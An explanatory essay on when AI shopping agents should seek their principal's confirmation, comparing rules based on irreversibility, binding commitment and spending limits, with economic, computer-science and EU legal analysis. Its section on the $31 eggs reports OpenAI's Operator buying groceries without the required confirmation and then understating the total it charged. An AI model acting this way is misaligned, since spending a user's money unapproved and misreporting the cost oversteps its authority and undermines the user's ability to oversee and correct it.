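# When an AI agent should ask before it commits: binding and reversible actions in transactions

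## What an agent does in a transaction, and where it could stop to ask

An AI agent is software that carries out a multi-step task for someone and chooses the steps itself. A transacting agent's task includes spending that person's money or making agreements in their name. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood distinguish such agents from ordinary chatbots by their ability to make binding commitments, including payments. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) also count search, negotiation and communication among the agent's tasks, so the agent does a good deal on the person's behalf before any money moves.

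The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for. The counterparty is the seller, buyer or other party the agent deals with. The agent is never a party to the transaction because, as Stern and Greenwood point out, software is not a legal entity and cannot enter an agreement or be held responsible for one. The consequences fall on people and companies, usually on the principal first.

The obvious protection is a confirmation, in which the principal approves one specific action before the agent takes it. But each confirmation takes some of the attention that the agent was supposed to save, and an agent that asks at every step is not much better than a website. Designers therefore have to choose a trigger, the condition that makes the agent stop and ask, and people disagree about what it should be.

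### Agents that already complete purchases

The question is practical because agents now buy things. In December 2025, Visa claimed to have completed hundreds of agent-initiated purchases on live payment systems, according to BetaNews' *Visa says AI agents will complete shopping purchases for you in 2026* (2025). Meta released a personal agent called Muse in the US and Canada in early September 2026. Within weeks, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people had started using it, that shopping was its most common use and that people spent an average of $200 per purchase, as Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reported. These are Meta's own figures, and the 10 million users may include people who haven't bought anything through Muse.

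OpenAI followed on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, pay at a shop's checkout. It is initially limited to adult Pro subscribers in the US with eligible US cards, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). Shopify, which runs the checkouts of many online shops, has begun to let agents in a buyer's browser place orders as well as fill carts, according to The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP*.

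Agents have also dealt with one another. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company gave 69 of its employees an agent each and $100 to spend, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings on an internal message board for a week. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met and handed over the goods. No agent went back to its human to approve a deal or to consult during the bidding. (A footnote adds that this does not reflect how Anthropic thinks agents should be deployed in the real world.)

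Agent purchases are still uncommon. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* notes that DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents. Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reported on a 2026 survey by the identity-software company Okta, in which 67% of consumers said they would be unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase before they had reviewed it, and 31% said they would be likely to.

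### The stages of a purchase

Take one household as a standing example. It gives its agent four errands:

- Book a hotel room for $600, at a refundable rate that allows free cancellation until two days before arrival.
- Buy a $180 flight on a fare that the airline will not refund.
- Order a $2,400 sofa, made to measure for an alcove.
- Haggle by message with a private seller over a used car. The seller is asking $9,000. The household would go as high as $8,500 and hopes to pay less.

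The prices are illustrative, and the flight would have to be with an airline that allows agents. Delta and United do not, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

Each errand begins with a search, in which the agent reads listings, compares prices and narrows the choice. None of this commits anybody, but mistakes can start here because the agent has an incomplete picture of what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for staff in six offices. Each agent chatted with its person for about five minutes and then ranked the books for them. The agent's ranking matched the person's preference on 61% of pairs of books. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and it may be, but random guessing would match on 50%.

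To go further, the agent has to disclose details. The hotel wants a name and dates, the sofa maker wants measurements and an address, and the car's seller would like to know what the household can afford. Software often shares such details without mentioning it. The Indian Express reported that when a dot buys something through ChatGPT Wallet, it automatically passes the shipping address and contact information to the merchant. Some disclosures happen well before any deal, and the other party still has the information if the deal falls through.

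The next steps are offer and acceptance. An offer is a proposal on definite terms that commits its maker if the other side agrees. An acceptance is agreement to those exact terms; a reply that changes them is a new offer.

In one sale from Project Deal, two agents reached a deal in only five messages. The buyer's agent posted that it was looking for a bicycle. The seller's agent replied that it had an old folding one and was thinking of "somewhere around $75", open to discussion, which is too loose to count as an offer. The buyer's agent proposed $55, the seller's agent countered with $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

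The buyer's agent could have stopped to ask before the last message, which was the acceptance, or before the $55 message. The $55 message mattered as much because if the seller's agent had said yes to it, there would have been a deal without another word from the buyer. An agent that haggles over a car and checks with the household only before accepting can therefore still commit the household by making an offer that the seller accepts.

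In an online shop, clicking a button starts the same two steps. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, an earlier purchase feature, in September 2025, ChatGPT sent the order to the merchant, which accepted or declined it before taking payment, according to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*. The buyer's last safe moment to back out was therefore before ChatGPT sent the order. Shopify makes agents stop at that point. Its software gives them one tool to inspect a checkout, another to change details such as the address or delivery option, and a third to place the order, which The Paypers says works only once the buyer has authorised it.

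ChatGPT Wallet asks for the user's approval at payment. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar. The card network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card number that the agent can use at the checkout. This works well enough for the flight, because ordering and paying happen at nearly the same time. For the car, they can be days apart. If the agent has already written "agreed, $8,200" to the seller, the household may owe $8,200 before any wallet asks for approval, and refusing to pay at that point could be a breach of contract.

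The next step is delivery, when some mistakes first become apparent. Other mistakes are visible earlier but still go through. One Project Deal participant ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The trading was visible on the company's message board, but participants could not intervene during it.

Finally, the buyer can often cancel within a certain period, either because the seller's terms allow it or because a statute gives consumers a withdrawal right, which lets them cancel within a set time without giving a reason. By then it is too late for the agent to ask for confirmation before buying, but a prompt report lets the principal spot a mistake while there is still time to cancel. This period does not always come last in the transaction. The household's right to cancel the hotel room starts on booking and ends two days before anyone arrives.

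### Binding and reversible are separate questions

A binding commitment is an act that gives the counterparty a legally enforceable claim on the principal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an agent's acts can probably have that effect under US law even when no human reviews them.

Three more terms describe what happens when the principal wants to go back:

- A reversible action is one after which the principal can restore the earlier position in full, by means open to the principal.
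- A compensable action leaves effects that the principal cannot erase but can offset at a cost. Returning a lamp for a refund less postage is an example.
- An irreversible action is one that the principal can neither undo nor offset at an acceptable cost.

Whether a step is binding is a separate question from whether it can be undone, though the two are easy to confuse. The household's errands show the difference.

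| | The principal can undo it | The principal cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **It binds the principal** | Booking the refundable hotel room | Buying the non-refundable flight; ordering the made-to-measure sofa |
| **It binds nobody** | Putting a hotel room in an online basket | Telling the car's seller that the household would pay $8,500 |

The hotel booking is a binding contract, and the hotel can keep the money if the household neither turns up nor cancels. But the household can cancel free of charge until the deadline. Telling the seller the household's top price doesn't oblige the household to buy, but it can't be undone. The seller now knows the figure and has little reason to settle for much less.

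Agents do reveal their principals' budgets. In the bicycle sale, the buyer's agent said in its first message that it had up to $100 for the right bike. This may have done its principal little harm, since every participant had the same $100 and the others could have guessed the limit. Revealing a family's budget for a car could do more harm, because the seller wouldn't already know it.

The table simplifies in two ways. Compensable actions fall between its columns, and which column they belong in depends on how much cost the principal will accept. Whether an action can be undone also changes with time. The hotel booking moves to the right-hand column when the cancellation deadline passes, even if the agent does nothing, and some sofa makers might let a buyer cancel an order until they cut the fabric.

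### Four positions on when to ask

There are four main positions on the trigger:

- **Ask only before irreversible actions.** The agent acts alone as long as the principal could later restore the earlier position or offset the damage at an acceptable cost.
- **Ask before every binding commitment.** The agent may search and prepare, but the principal approves each step that would create an enforceable claim, however easy it is to cancel.
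- **Ask above a limit.** The agent acts alone up to a monetary threshold and asks about anything larger.
- **Authorise in advance and correct afterwards.** The principal gives the agent a mandate, a record of what it may do and within what limits, and later cancels or returns whatever went wrong.

Companies already use both approval for each purchase and authority given in advance. ChatGPT Wallet and Shopify's checkout ask before every purchase. This is close to asking before every binding commitment, but it does not cover promises the agent makes in messages. According to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, Walmart announced in October 2026 that customers would approve each purchase by an agent by default but could instead let it spend up to a set limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart may still ask for extra approval within the limit. Reporters at the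 Utah broadcaster KSL tested an Amazon tool that uses advance authority to watch a product's price and buy when it falls far enough.

Visa told Fortune (2026) that it expected most agent purchases to need the consumer's approval at first, but that after perhaps a thousand approvals the agent might offer to stop checking. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the controls Visa and OpenAI planned in June 2026 included spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT Wallet users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance.

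How often an agent should consult the person it negotiates for is less settled. Anthropic is weighing the question and has explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, according to unnamed sources in the Financial Times, cited in 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026).

The rule for when an agent asks affects even one household's errands. An agent that asks only before irreversible actions books the hotel room alone and stops at the flight, the sofa and the car. It should also stop before it reveals the $8,500, if its designers counted disclosing information as irreversible. An agent that asks before every binding commitment stops at the hotel room too, but may reveal the $8,500 without asking. An agent with a $200 spending limit buys the $180 flight without asking, but interrupts the household about a $600 room that could have been cancelled for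 free. With a mandate, the household sets its dates, fabric and top price once and hears nothing more until the bookings and receipts arrive. If the agent got the dates wrong, the household can still cancel the room, but it loses the fare.

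## The case for asking only before actions that cannot be undone

Suppose that every question from the agent takes someone in the household a minute, because they have to stop what they are doing, remember the errand and read the details. Checking the refundable hotel room saves very little, because the household could cancel a bad booking later for free, while checking the flight could save $180. If the household only has patience for a few questions, the agent should ask about the flight, the sofa and the car.

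This is the main argument for the irreversible-only rule. Under this rule, the agent asks before taking any action that its principal could not undo or offset at an acceptable cost, and reports all other actions afterwards.

Unnecessary questions may also lead users to answer the necessary ones carelessly. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), a security design for AI agents, limits how often the software may ask for approval, because an attacker could flood a user with harmless-looking requests until the user approves them by reflex. Even without an attacker, an agent that asks before booking every refundable room could teach its user to tap "yes" without reading.

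Asking first isn't always the cautious choice, either. If the agent waits for an answer while the household's phone is in a drawer at work, somebody else may take the last room near the wedding. If the agent books the refundable room now, the household can still decide whether to keep it. By default, Parallax treats a request as refused if nobody answers within five minutes. That is sensible when the request is to delete files, but less so when a room is about to sell out.

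People also notice some mistakes only when they see a result. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes users who watch an agent work and realise that they left out a constraint or that their priorities have changed. A household might approve "hotel near the station" in advance and notice only from the booking that the city has two stations. If the booking is refundable, making it and then correcting it may work better than asking first.

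### What an open option is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the logic behind the hotel-room example in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered wilderness that somebody could either develop or preserve. Development is permanent, whereas preserved land can still be developed later. People don't yet know how valuable the wilderness will be, but they will learn more over time.

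A planner who ignores future learning compares the expected benefits of building and preserving, and may decide to build. A planner who considers it gives preservation extra value, because new information is useful only if there is still a decision to make. Arrow and Fisher named this extra value quasi-option value, and Claude Henry published a closely related result in the same year. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) summarises the idea: a rational person who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today.

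Arrow and Fisher assume a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about average outcomes, so their result does not depend on risk aversion. They conclude that an efficient policy will generally involve "some restriction of the activity", which does not imply a ban on irreversible actions. A check before an irreversible purchase is one such restriction.

Air fares make a convenient example. An airline sells the same seat for €300 with no refund or for €340 with a full refund. Let *p* be the probability that the household will want to cancel. The fixed fare costs €300 whatever happens, and the refundable fare costs €340 × (1 − *p*) on average. The refundable fare is therefore cheaper on average when:

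340 × (1 − *p*) < 300, or *p* > 1 − 300/340 ≈ 12%

If the household has a 5% chance of cancelling, the refundable fare costs €323 on average, which is €23 more than the fixed fare. At a 20% chance, it costs €272 on average, which is €28 less than the fixed fare.

Suppose the trip is worth €500 to the household if it goes and nothing if it doesn't, and the chance of cancelling is 20%. A household that ignores the possibility of changing its mind would value the refundable ticket at 0.8 × €500 − €340 = €60. A household that plans to cancel if necessary pays only when it travels, so it values the same ticket at 0.8 × (€500 − €340) = €128. The €68 difference is the quasi-option value. It exceeds the €40 that the refund costs by €28, which is the saving above.

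(A separate measure, which Dixit and Pindyck developed for investment decisions, goes by the similar name of option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats the two as distinct concepts.)

*p* should also include the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the household's plans change 5% of the time and the agent, independently, gets the dates wrong 10% of the time. The chance that the household will want its money back is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. The household should buy the refundable fare if it uses this agent, even though it should buy the fixed fare when booking for itself.

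Asking is another way to get information before committing. If the household knows that the wedding may move, the agent would like to know it too. With a refundable ticket, the household can mention the wedding tomorrow and lose nothing. With a fixed one, the information is only useful before the purchase, so that is when the agent should ask. (Even then, whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost.)

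However, an agent that asks can learn only what its principal already knows. The OECD notes that quasi-option value requires an opportunity to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. If the household doesn't yet know whether a grandparent will be well enough to travel in June, asking today won't help, but a refundable fare will, provided the household finds out before the refund expires.

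The classical result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, which economists call the irreversibility effect, is that learning favours the more flexible decision. It covers all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount chosen. It can fail when someone chooses how much to invest and the benefits are not proportional, so *Option Value and Flexibility* overstates the result by saying that learning always favours flexibility. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect still holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails for people who are very unwilling to trade consumption now against consumption later.

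These exceptions matter less here than in climate policy, because a ticket is an all-or-nothing purchase, and the theory is strongest for all-or-nothing choices. Rauchs and Willinger also found in a laboratory experiment that their subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's result.

This rule makes refundable fares the easiest choice for an agent, because it can buy them without asking but must ask before buying fixed fares. For a household that cancels only 5% of the time, that choice wastes an average of €23 per ticket, or €460 over 20 tickets, so the household might reasonably prefer to be asked.

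### How computer science grades reversibility

Programmers have needed to undo things for a long time, and they have several definitions of what undoing means.

The strictest definition of reversibility comes from AI planning, which searches for sequences of actions that lead to a goal. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that classical planning treats an action as reversible if some further sequence of actions restores the state that existed before it. Putting a hotel room in an online basket passes this test because the agent can take it out again. Later researchers treated reversibility as a matter of degree, in some cases by training software to estimate how easily it could return to an earlier state.

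A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing. It locks the records involved, and if any step fails, it restores them. This becomes impractical when a transaction lasts for hours, because other users have to wait for the locked records. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long transaction into shorter steps that each take effect immediately. The programmer pairs each step with a compensating step. If the third step fails, the system runs the compensating step for the second, then the one for the first.

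A compensating step only has to leave things in an acceptable state, even if it doesn't restore the original state exactly. For example, an airline may cancel a reservation but keep a fee. Most commerce works this way, so the saga is a better model for a purchase than the strict planning definition.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose the household's hotel room and flight are for the same trip. If the agent books the room first and the flight then sells out, it can cancel the room for free. If it buys the flight first and then finds no room, the household has a $180 ticket and nowhere to stay. Zhai and colleagues likewise suggest leaving irreversible steps until late. The agent would then ask just before buying the flight, when the room was already on hold and the household could see the whole plan.

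Researchers have adapted sagas for AI agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating steps while it sets up a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. In another system, STRATUS, an "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken so that it can reverse them.

*Revisable by Design* brings these ideas together in four classes, which map fairly naturally onto purchases:

| Class | What defines it | Example in a purchase |
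|---|---|---|
| **Idempotent** | It changes nothing in the outside world | Reading fares and room descriptions |
| **Reversible** | A second action undoes it exactly | Putting a room in an online basket |
| **Compensable** | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves an acceptable result | Booking a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee |
| **Irreversible** | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Making a payment that has settled |

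The ticket and the settled payment are Zhai and colleagues' own examples. ("Idempotent" is a slightly odd label. Programmers usually apply it to any action that has the same effect whether they run it once or twice, including actions that change something the first time.)

Under the irreversible-only rule, the agent asks only before actions in the fourth class, those that are irreversible. Which actions belong to that class depends on the buyer. A ticket with a cancellation fee of 90% of the fare might be compensable for a large company but irreversible for a student.

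In their experiments, Zhai and colleagues labelled the software tools in advance and put hotel booking in the compensable class. A fixed label would not fit the household's room booking, which changes class when the cancellation deadline passes.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, it cannot avoid the cost of compensating for it, however intelligent it is. If the conflicting action was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the user's new instructions. Both results follow directly from the definitions, so they clarify the argument for the rule without adding evidence for it.

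In their experiment, agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3 worked through simulated tasks, such as arranging a trip, in which the user's instructions changed partway through. In one arrangement, the agent had the new instructions from the beginning, as if it had asked. In another, it had to go back to the first action that conflicted with them, compensate for it and plan again. A second language model graded the outcomes from 1 to 5.

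When every tool in the simulation was reversible or only read information, the agents that learned late scored 3.70 on average and those that knew from the start scored 3.89, a gap of 0.19 points. In the three settings with some compensable or irreversible tools, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.77 points. Finding out late therefore did less damage when the agent could undo everything, which is consistent with the rule. But the gap did not grow steadily as the share of reversible tools fell, and the hotels and payments were simulated, so the results affected no real people.

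Repair also wasted fairly little work. In the main experiment, going back to the first conflict produced about the same quality as restarting the task (3.07 against 3.17), and the agent discarded an average of 0.78 steps instead of 11.41.

### How agent designs put the rule into practice

Several designs from 2026 use irreversibility as a trigger, but they usually combine it with something else.

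In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, propose an operating system for agents. It lets an agent use "low-risk, reversible, and auditable capabilities" automatically, but requires explicit confirmation for "high-risk, irreversible, or real-world commitment-bearing capabilities".

Because the refundable hotel booking is "commitment-bearing", AgenticOS would apparently stop for confirmation even though the household could cancel free of charge. Zhao and colleagues want confirmation because, they argue, software cannot take over final responsibility for signing a contract or transferring funds. That reason has little to do with whether the action can be undone. When a person confirms an action, the system records who they are and what they approved. AgenticOS is a conceptual design, so the paper proposes when an agent should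 ask but does not test the proposal.

Fokou comes closer to the rule of asking only before irreversible actions, partly by making more actions reversible. Before an agent overwrites or deletes something, Parallax takes a snapshot that the user can restore. By default, it keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. Fokou therefore claims that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible". For irreversible actions outside that domain, such as some calls to other companies' services, he recommends requiring human approval.

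Restoring a snapshot can't reverse most of the important parts of a purchase. It can recover the household's packing list if the agent deletes it, but it can't get $180 back from an airline. For a buying agent, most of the protection therefore comes from the approval requirement.

Before the agent acts, POLAR, the system from Kang and colleagues, searches for a way to undo the action. It relies on a human expert's list of which actions undo or compensate for which others. POLAR gives each undo path a score from 0 to 1, equal to the score of its lowest-scoring step. An irreversible step scores 0, and a compensable step scores lower the greater the loss from compensating for it. For example, if the expert had full confidence in a cancellation and gave its fee a loss weight of 0.1, the step would score 0.9.

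In its strict mode, POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80, so it would allow the first booking and block the second. Another mode, which is closer to the irreversible-only rule, prompts the user with "Do you confirm? (yes/no)" when POLAR finds no undo path and the user has not recently agreed to the action.

Only the strict mode has comparative results. In a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, it improved average task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry. On the airline tasks, it raised the scores of four of the six models but lowered those of the two that had scored highest without it. These scores measure completed tasks, and Kang and colleagues caution that they do not directly measure prevented harm. The scores also provide little evidence about how well asking works, because the agent in this mode refuses instead.

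### What has to be true for the rule to work

To apply this rule, someone has to know beforehand which actions the principal can undo, and this is partly a problem of definition. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Even a full refund does not return the hour the household spent getting it. Someone must also decide which losses the rule should ignore, and two households could reasonably decide differently.

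An agent can also be wrong about whether an action can be undone. Cancellation terms vary by rate, and an agent that misreads "free changes" as "free cancellation" will go ahead when it should have asked. Kang and colleagues warn that even an undo path their software has derived step by step is only a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed.

Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. If the household with the €340 fare discovers a reason to cancel before the refund expires only half the time, it gets its money back half as often. The refundable fare is then worth buying only when the chance of needing to cancel exceeds about 24%, twice the earlier figure. A household that never reads its booking emails gets no benefit from the extra €40.

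The timing of a change in instructions matters in software too. Zhai and colleagues tested this in simulations with scripted stand-ins for the language model. Agents discarded no steps when the change came before any compensable or irreversible action, and an average of 2.10 steps when it came after all of them.

Asking only before actions that cannot be undone saves the household some attention, but less than the number of avoided questions suggests. The agent can book a refundable hotel room without asking, but somebody still has to read the receipt, which weakens the argument from scarce attention. Receipts are easier to deal with because the household can read ten together on a Sunday evening, whereas questions arrive when the agent needs answers.

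Once someone notices a mistake, undoing it requires a record of the original action. To cancel the right booking, an agent needs to know what it booked, on what terms and on whose instructions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviews 435 works relevant to agents that retain information between tasks. It finds that research has focused more on storing and retrieving that information than on governing it or recovering from errors in it, and describes rollback as "the rarest capability".

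Finally, undoing has to be cheap for everyone, including the seller. When the household cancels for free, the hotel has already kept a room off the market and may not find another guest. Hotels can afford this when most people book one room and turn up. An agent that asks only before irreversible actions could hold three refundable rooms while the household decides, without asking about any of them. If enough agents did that, hotels would have good reason to shorten the free cancellation period or charge for cancellations, and agents would then have to ask about bookings they can now make alone.

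## The case for asking before every binding commitment

Even the refundable hotel room, the best example for the irreversible-only rule, can cost the household money. A bad booking is free only if someone spots the mistake before free cancellation ends. Otherwise the household owes $600 for a room on the wrong weekend.

Suppose again that the agent gets the dates wrong 10% of the time, and that the household would catch the error if asked. A question about the $180 flight then saves $18 on average. A question about the room saves $60 multiplied by *m*, the chance that the household would otherwise miss the mistake until too late. If *m* is one half, the saving is $30. The question about the refundable room is worth more than the question about the flight whenever:

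600 × *m* > 180, or *m* > 30%

A household that rarely reads its booking emails could easily be above 30%. It would do better with an agent that asks before every binding commitment, even one that is easy to cancel.

### What changes at the moment of commitment

Before the agent places an order, the household can back out by doing nothing, but afterwards it has to pay unless it cancels. To cancel, it has to notice the mistake, find a term or a law that allows cancellation, meet the deadline and follow the seller's procedure. If the seller claims that no cancellation arrived, the household may have to prove that it sent one.

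It is also fairly easy to state which actions are binding. Ordering a ticket binds every buyer, while whether the purchase counts as irreversible depends on who is buying. An auditor can check the agent's orders against the household's records to find any that weren't approved beforehand. To audit the irreversible-only rule, the auditor would also need the cancellation terms at the time of each purchase and some idea of what cancellation fee the household would accept.

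Software outside the agent can enforce the rule too, at least in shops. With ChatGPT Wallet, the agent has no card token to pay with until the user approves. A wallet that required approval only for irreversible purchases would need every seller's refund terms.

Binding commitments are harder to identify in a negotiation. An agent haggling over a car has to recognise that "we could do $8,200" may be an offer the seller can accept.

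### The order button in European law

EU consumer law already has a checkpoint at the moment of commitment. Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2011) covers online contracts that oblige a consumer to pay. Directly before the consumer orders, the trader must show them the key facts, including the main characteristics of the goods or service and the total price.

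The trader must also ensure that the consumer "explicitly acknowledges that the order implies an obligation to pay". If the consumer orders by pressing a button, the button's label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. If the trader does not meet these requirements, the contract does not bind the consumer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this strictly in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022). It held that only the words on the button count, so a clear explanation elsewhere on the page does not make up for a vague label. According to Deka Chambers' *A Recent Development in Consumer Protection* (2022), the judges left a German court to decide whether the German word for "booking" was clear enough.

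In another German case, the customer would have to pay only if a service succeeded in enforcing the customer's rights. According to the European documentation centre CDE Almería, the Court held that the trader's duty applies even when payment depends on a later condition. The Court added that a consumer who is not bound by a defective order may still choose to confirm it.

Article 8(2) makes no exception for purchases the consumer can cancel. The same directive gives consumers a right to withdraw from many online contracts, and traders still need a properly labelled button for those contracts. EU lawmakers evidently thought consumers should make a clear decision at the start even if they can cancel later. This is good support for asking before every binding commitment.

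Article 8(2) is only an analogy, though, because it regulates traders. It does not cover when developers should make their agents ask, and it does not protect the household when it buys a car from a private seller. The UK has the same rule in regulations from 2013, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

### Whether an agent can press the button

Article 8(2) was written on the assumption that a person would place the order. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, the law professor Busch (2026) considers it unclear whether an agent can give the acknowledgement on a consumer's behalf or whether the consumer must confirm separately. Some agents click through websites as a person would, but others exchange structured messages directly with the shop's software. Those exchanges involve no button, so nobody can comply with a rule about the button's label.

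The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* starts from the view that, for contracts generally, a "digital assistant" is a tool and everything it does counts as the consumer's own act. But the Institute, an association that proposes legal reforms, adds the condition that consumers have enough control to justify holding them to the result, including a chance to approve or object before the contract binds them.

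The opposing view is that the acknowledgement exists to make a person aware of a debt, which software clicking a button does not do. Busch accepts that genuine, informed consent will still matter when machines do the ordering, but he suggests that the law may need to clarify that an agent can give the acknowledgement. He wanted the Digital Fairness Act, then in preparation, to settle the question.

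Pinsent Masons argues in *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce* that UK consumer law requires the buyer to understand key information, such as cancellation rights, when the contract forms. A shop that gives this information only to an agent has probably not met this requirement. The firm suggests that retailers could require an agent to send back the buyer's confirmation that they have understood the terms.

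Another law firm reaches a different conclusion about whether the buyer is bound. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) treats the AI as an instrument and argues that its user is bound by the terms it accepts, provided that the seller made reasonable efforts to disclose them and complied with the law. Even people who shop for themselves can be bound by terms they haven't read. Cripps also points out that a merchant can't tell whether a customer is using an AI system, which makes Pinsent Masons' suggestion hard to carry out when an agent browses like a person.

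The two firms partly address different questions. Cripps focuses mainly on whether the seller's terms become part of the contract, and Pinsent Masons on whether the retailer has met its duties under consumer law. A court could conceivably hold the household to a purchase and still find that the retailer had failed to inform the household properly.

While the law is unsettled, asking the household to confirm is the safer choice for everyone. If the agent shows someone the goods, the total price and the cancellation terms before ordering, a person has received the information however the law is settled. Shops in the EU have a particular reason to want this, because if a court decided that an agent's click did not count as an acknowledgement, the buyer could back out of a bad purchase and confirm a good one.

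Even then, approval in the agent's app may not be enough for the shop. The app's developer chooses the words on the approval screen, and after *Fuhrmann-2* a shop might not want to depend on a label someone else wrote.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft tell their agents to do

Developers have mostly avoided legal terms. When OpenAI launched Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, it said the agent should ask for approval before "any significant action", such as submitting an order or sending an email, Futurism reported. For its successor, ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used the phrase "actions of consequence", according to Futurism's *Double Agent*. AARP quotes a third version, "actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase", and reports that OpenAI also trained ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers.

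None of these phrases mentions whether the action is binding or whether the user can undo it. In practice, they cover every purchase, so the agent should ask about the refundable room. They also cover emails, including many that commit nobody to anything. That helps with the car, because an agent that asks before sending each email will stop before it makes an offer or reveals the household's limit.

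Microsoft has published its instructions in full for one system. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source research prototype that checks each action before an agent carries it out. The developer first labels every type of action:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The system asks the user.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling a page. The system goes ahead.
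- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. The system passes the decision to a language model that acts as a judge.

People buy things online by clicking buttons, so most purchases presumably go to the judge. Its instructions require approval if an action is "irreversible or is potentially harmful or impactful". The system must therefore ask if the action could "require complex steps to undo", affects privacy or could affect other people in any impactful way.

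In the instructions' examples, submitting a form, sending an email, making a purchase and typing potentially sensitive information all need approval, but entering an ordinary search query does not. In unclear cases, the judge should "err on the side of caution and require human approval".

The labels suggest asking only before irreversible actions, but the examples list purchases without any exception for refundable ones. A judge that followed the examples would ask about the hotel room and about a contact form that bound nobody, so Microsoft's rule is broader than asking before binding commitments. Mozannar and colleagues switched these approvals off when they measured how well the system completed tasks on its own, so those scores don't measure how often the judge interrupts people or whether it does so at the right moments.

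### The $31 eggs

Operator's rule failed in a February 2025 test by the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler. According to his column, republished by the NZ Herald, he asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery services where he had saved his credit cards.

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to the delivery service Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added $18.24 in delivery charges, other fees and a tip.

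The charges Fowler listed add up to $31.43, the same total given in *Incident 1028* of the AI Incident Database. That entry relies on a single press report, so it does not independently confirm Fowler's account. But OpenAI did not dispute the story. It told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was investigating why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask.

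One purchase can't show how often this happened, though "occasionally" suggests more than once. The purchase does show why cancelling later is a weak substitute for asking first. Fowler learned of it from his card app, and Operator's report understated the total by $11.75, giving it as $19.68. A household that relied on such reports to catch mistakes would have been checking the wrong figure.

Another of Fowler's tests went better because he checked Operator's claim before agreeing to anything. Operator told him it had found an internet plan for $13 a month, but its browser window showed that the plan cost $13 less than his current one. When he asked for the full price, Operator gave the correct figure and also found that it would rise after the introductory period. If Operator had switched his plan without asking, he might have discovered the real price on his next bill.

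The egg order also shows a weakness in how OpenAI applied its rule. Operator was supposed to ask, but nothing in Fowler's account suggests that anything would have stopped it from ordering without asking. ChatGPT Wallet's token is a better safeguard against this failure because it doesn't depend on the agent asking. It would not protect a user whose agent was logged in to a shop that already had the user's card.

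### A pint of milk and a used car

The main objection is that this rule treats every commitment alike. A household that lets its agent restock the kitchen would have to approve the milk as well as the car. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of purchases and each mistake wastes the whole price. Checking a $12 grocery order then saves at most $1.20 on average, while checking an $8,200 car saves up to $820. At four small orders a week and a minute for each approval, the household would spend about three and a half hours a year on groceries alone. It might also stop reading the requests properly and so miss a more serious mistake when buying the car.

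Magentic-UI has the same problem. Mozannar and colleagues describe an employee who books a shuttle to work and saves the steps so the agent can repeat them. Saving the steps does not count as approving future bookings, so an agent that followed the judge's instructions would still ask the employee to approve each one.

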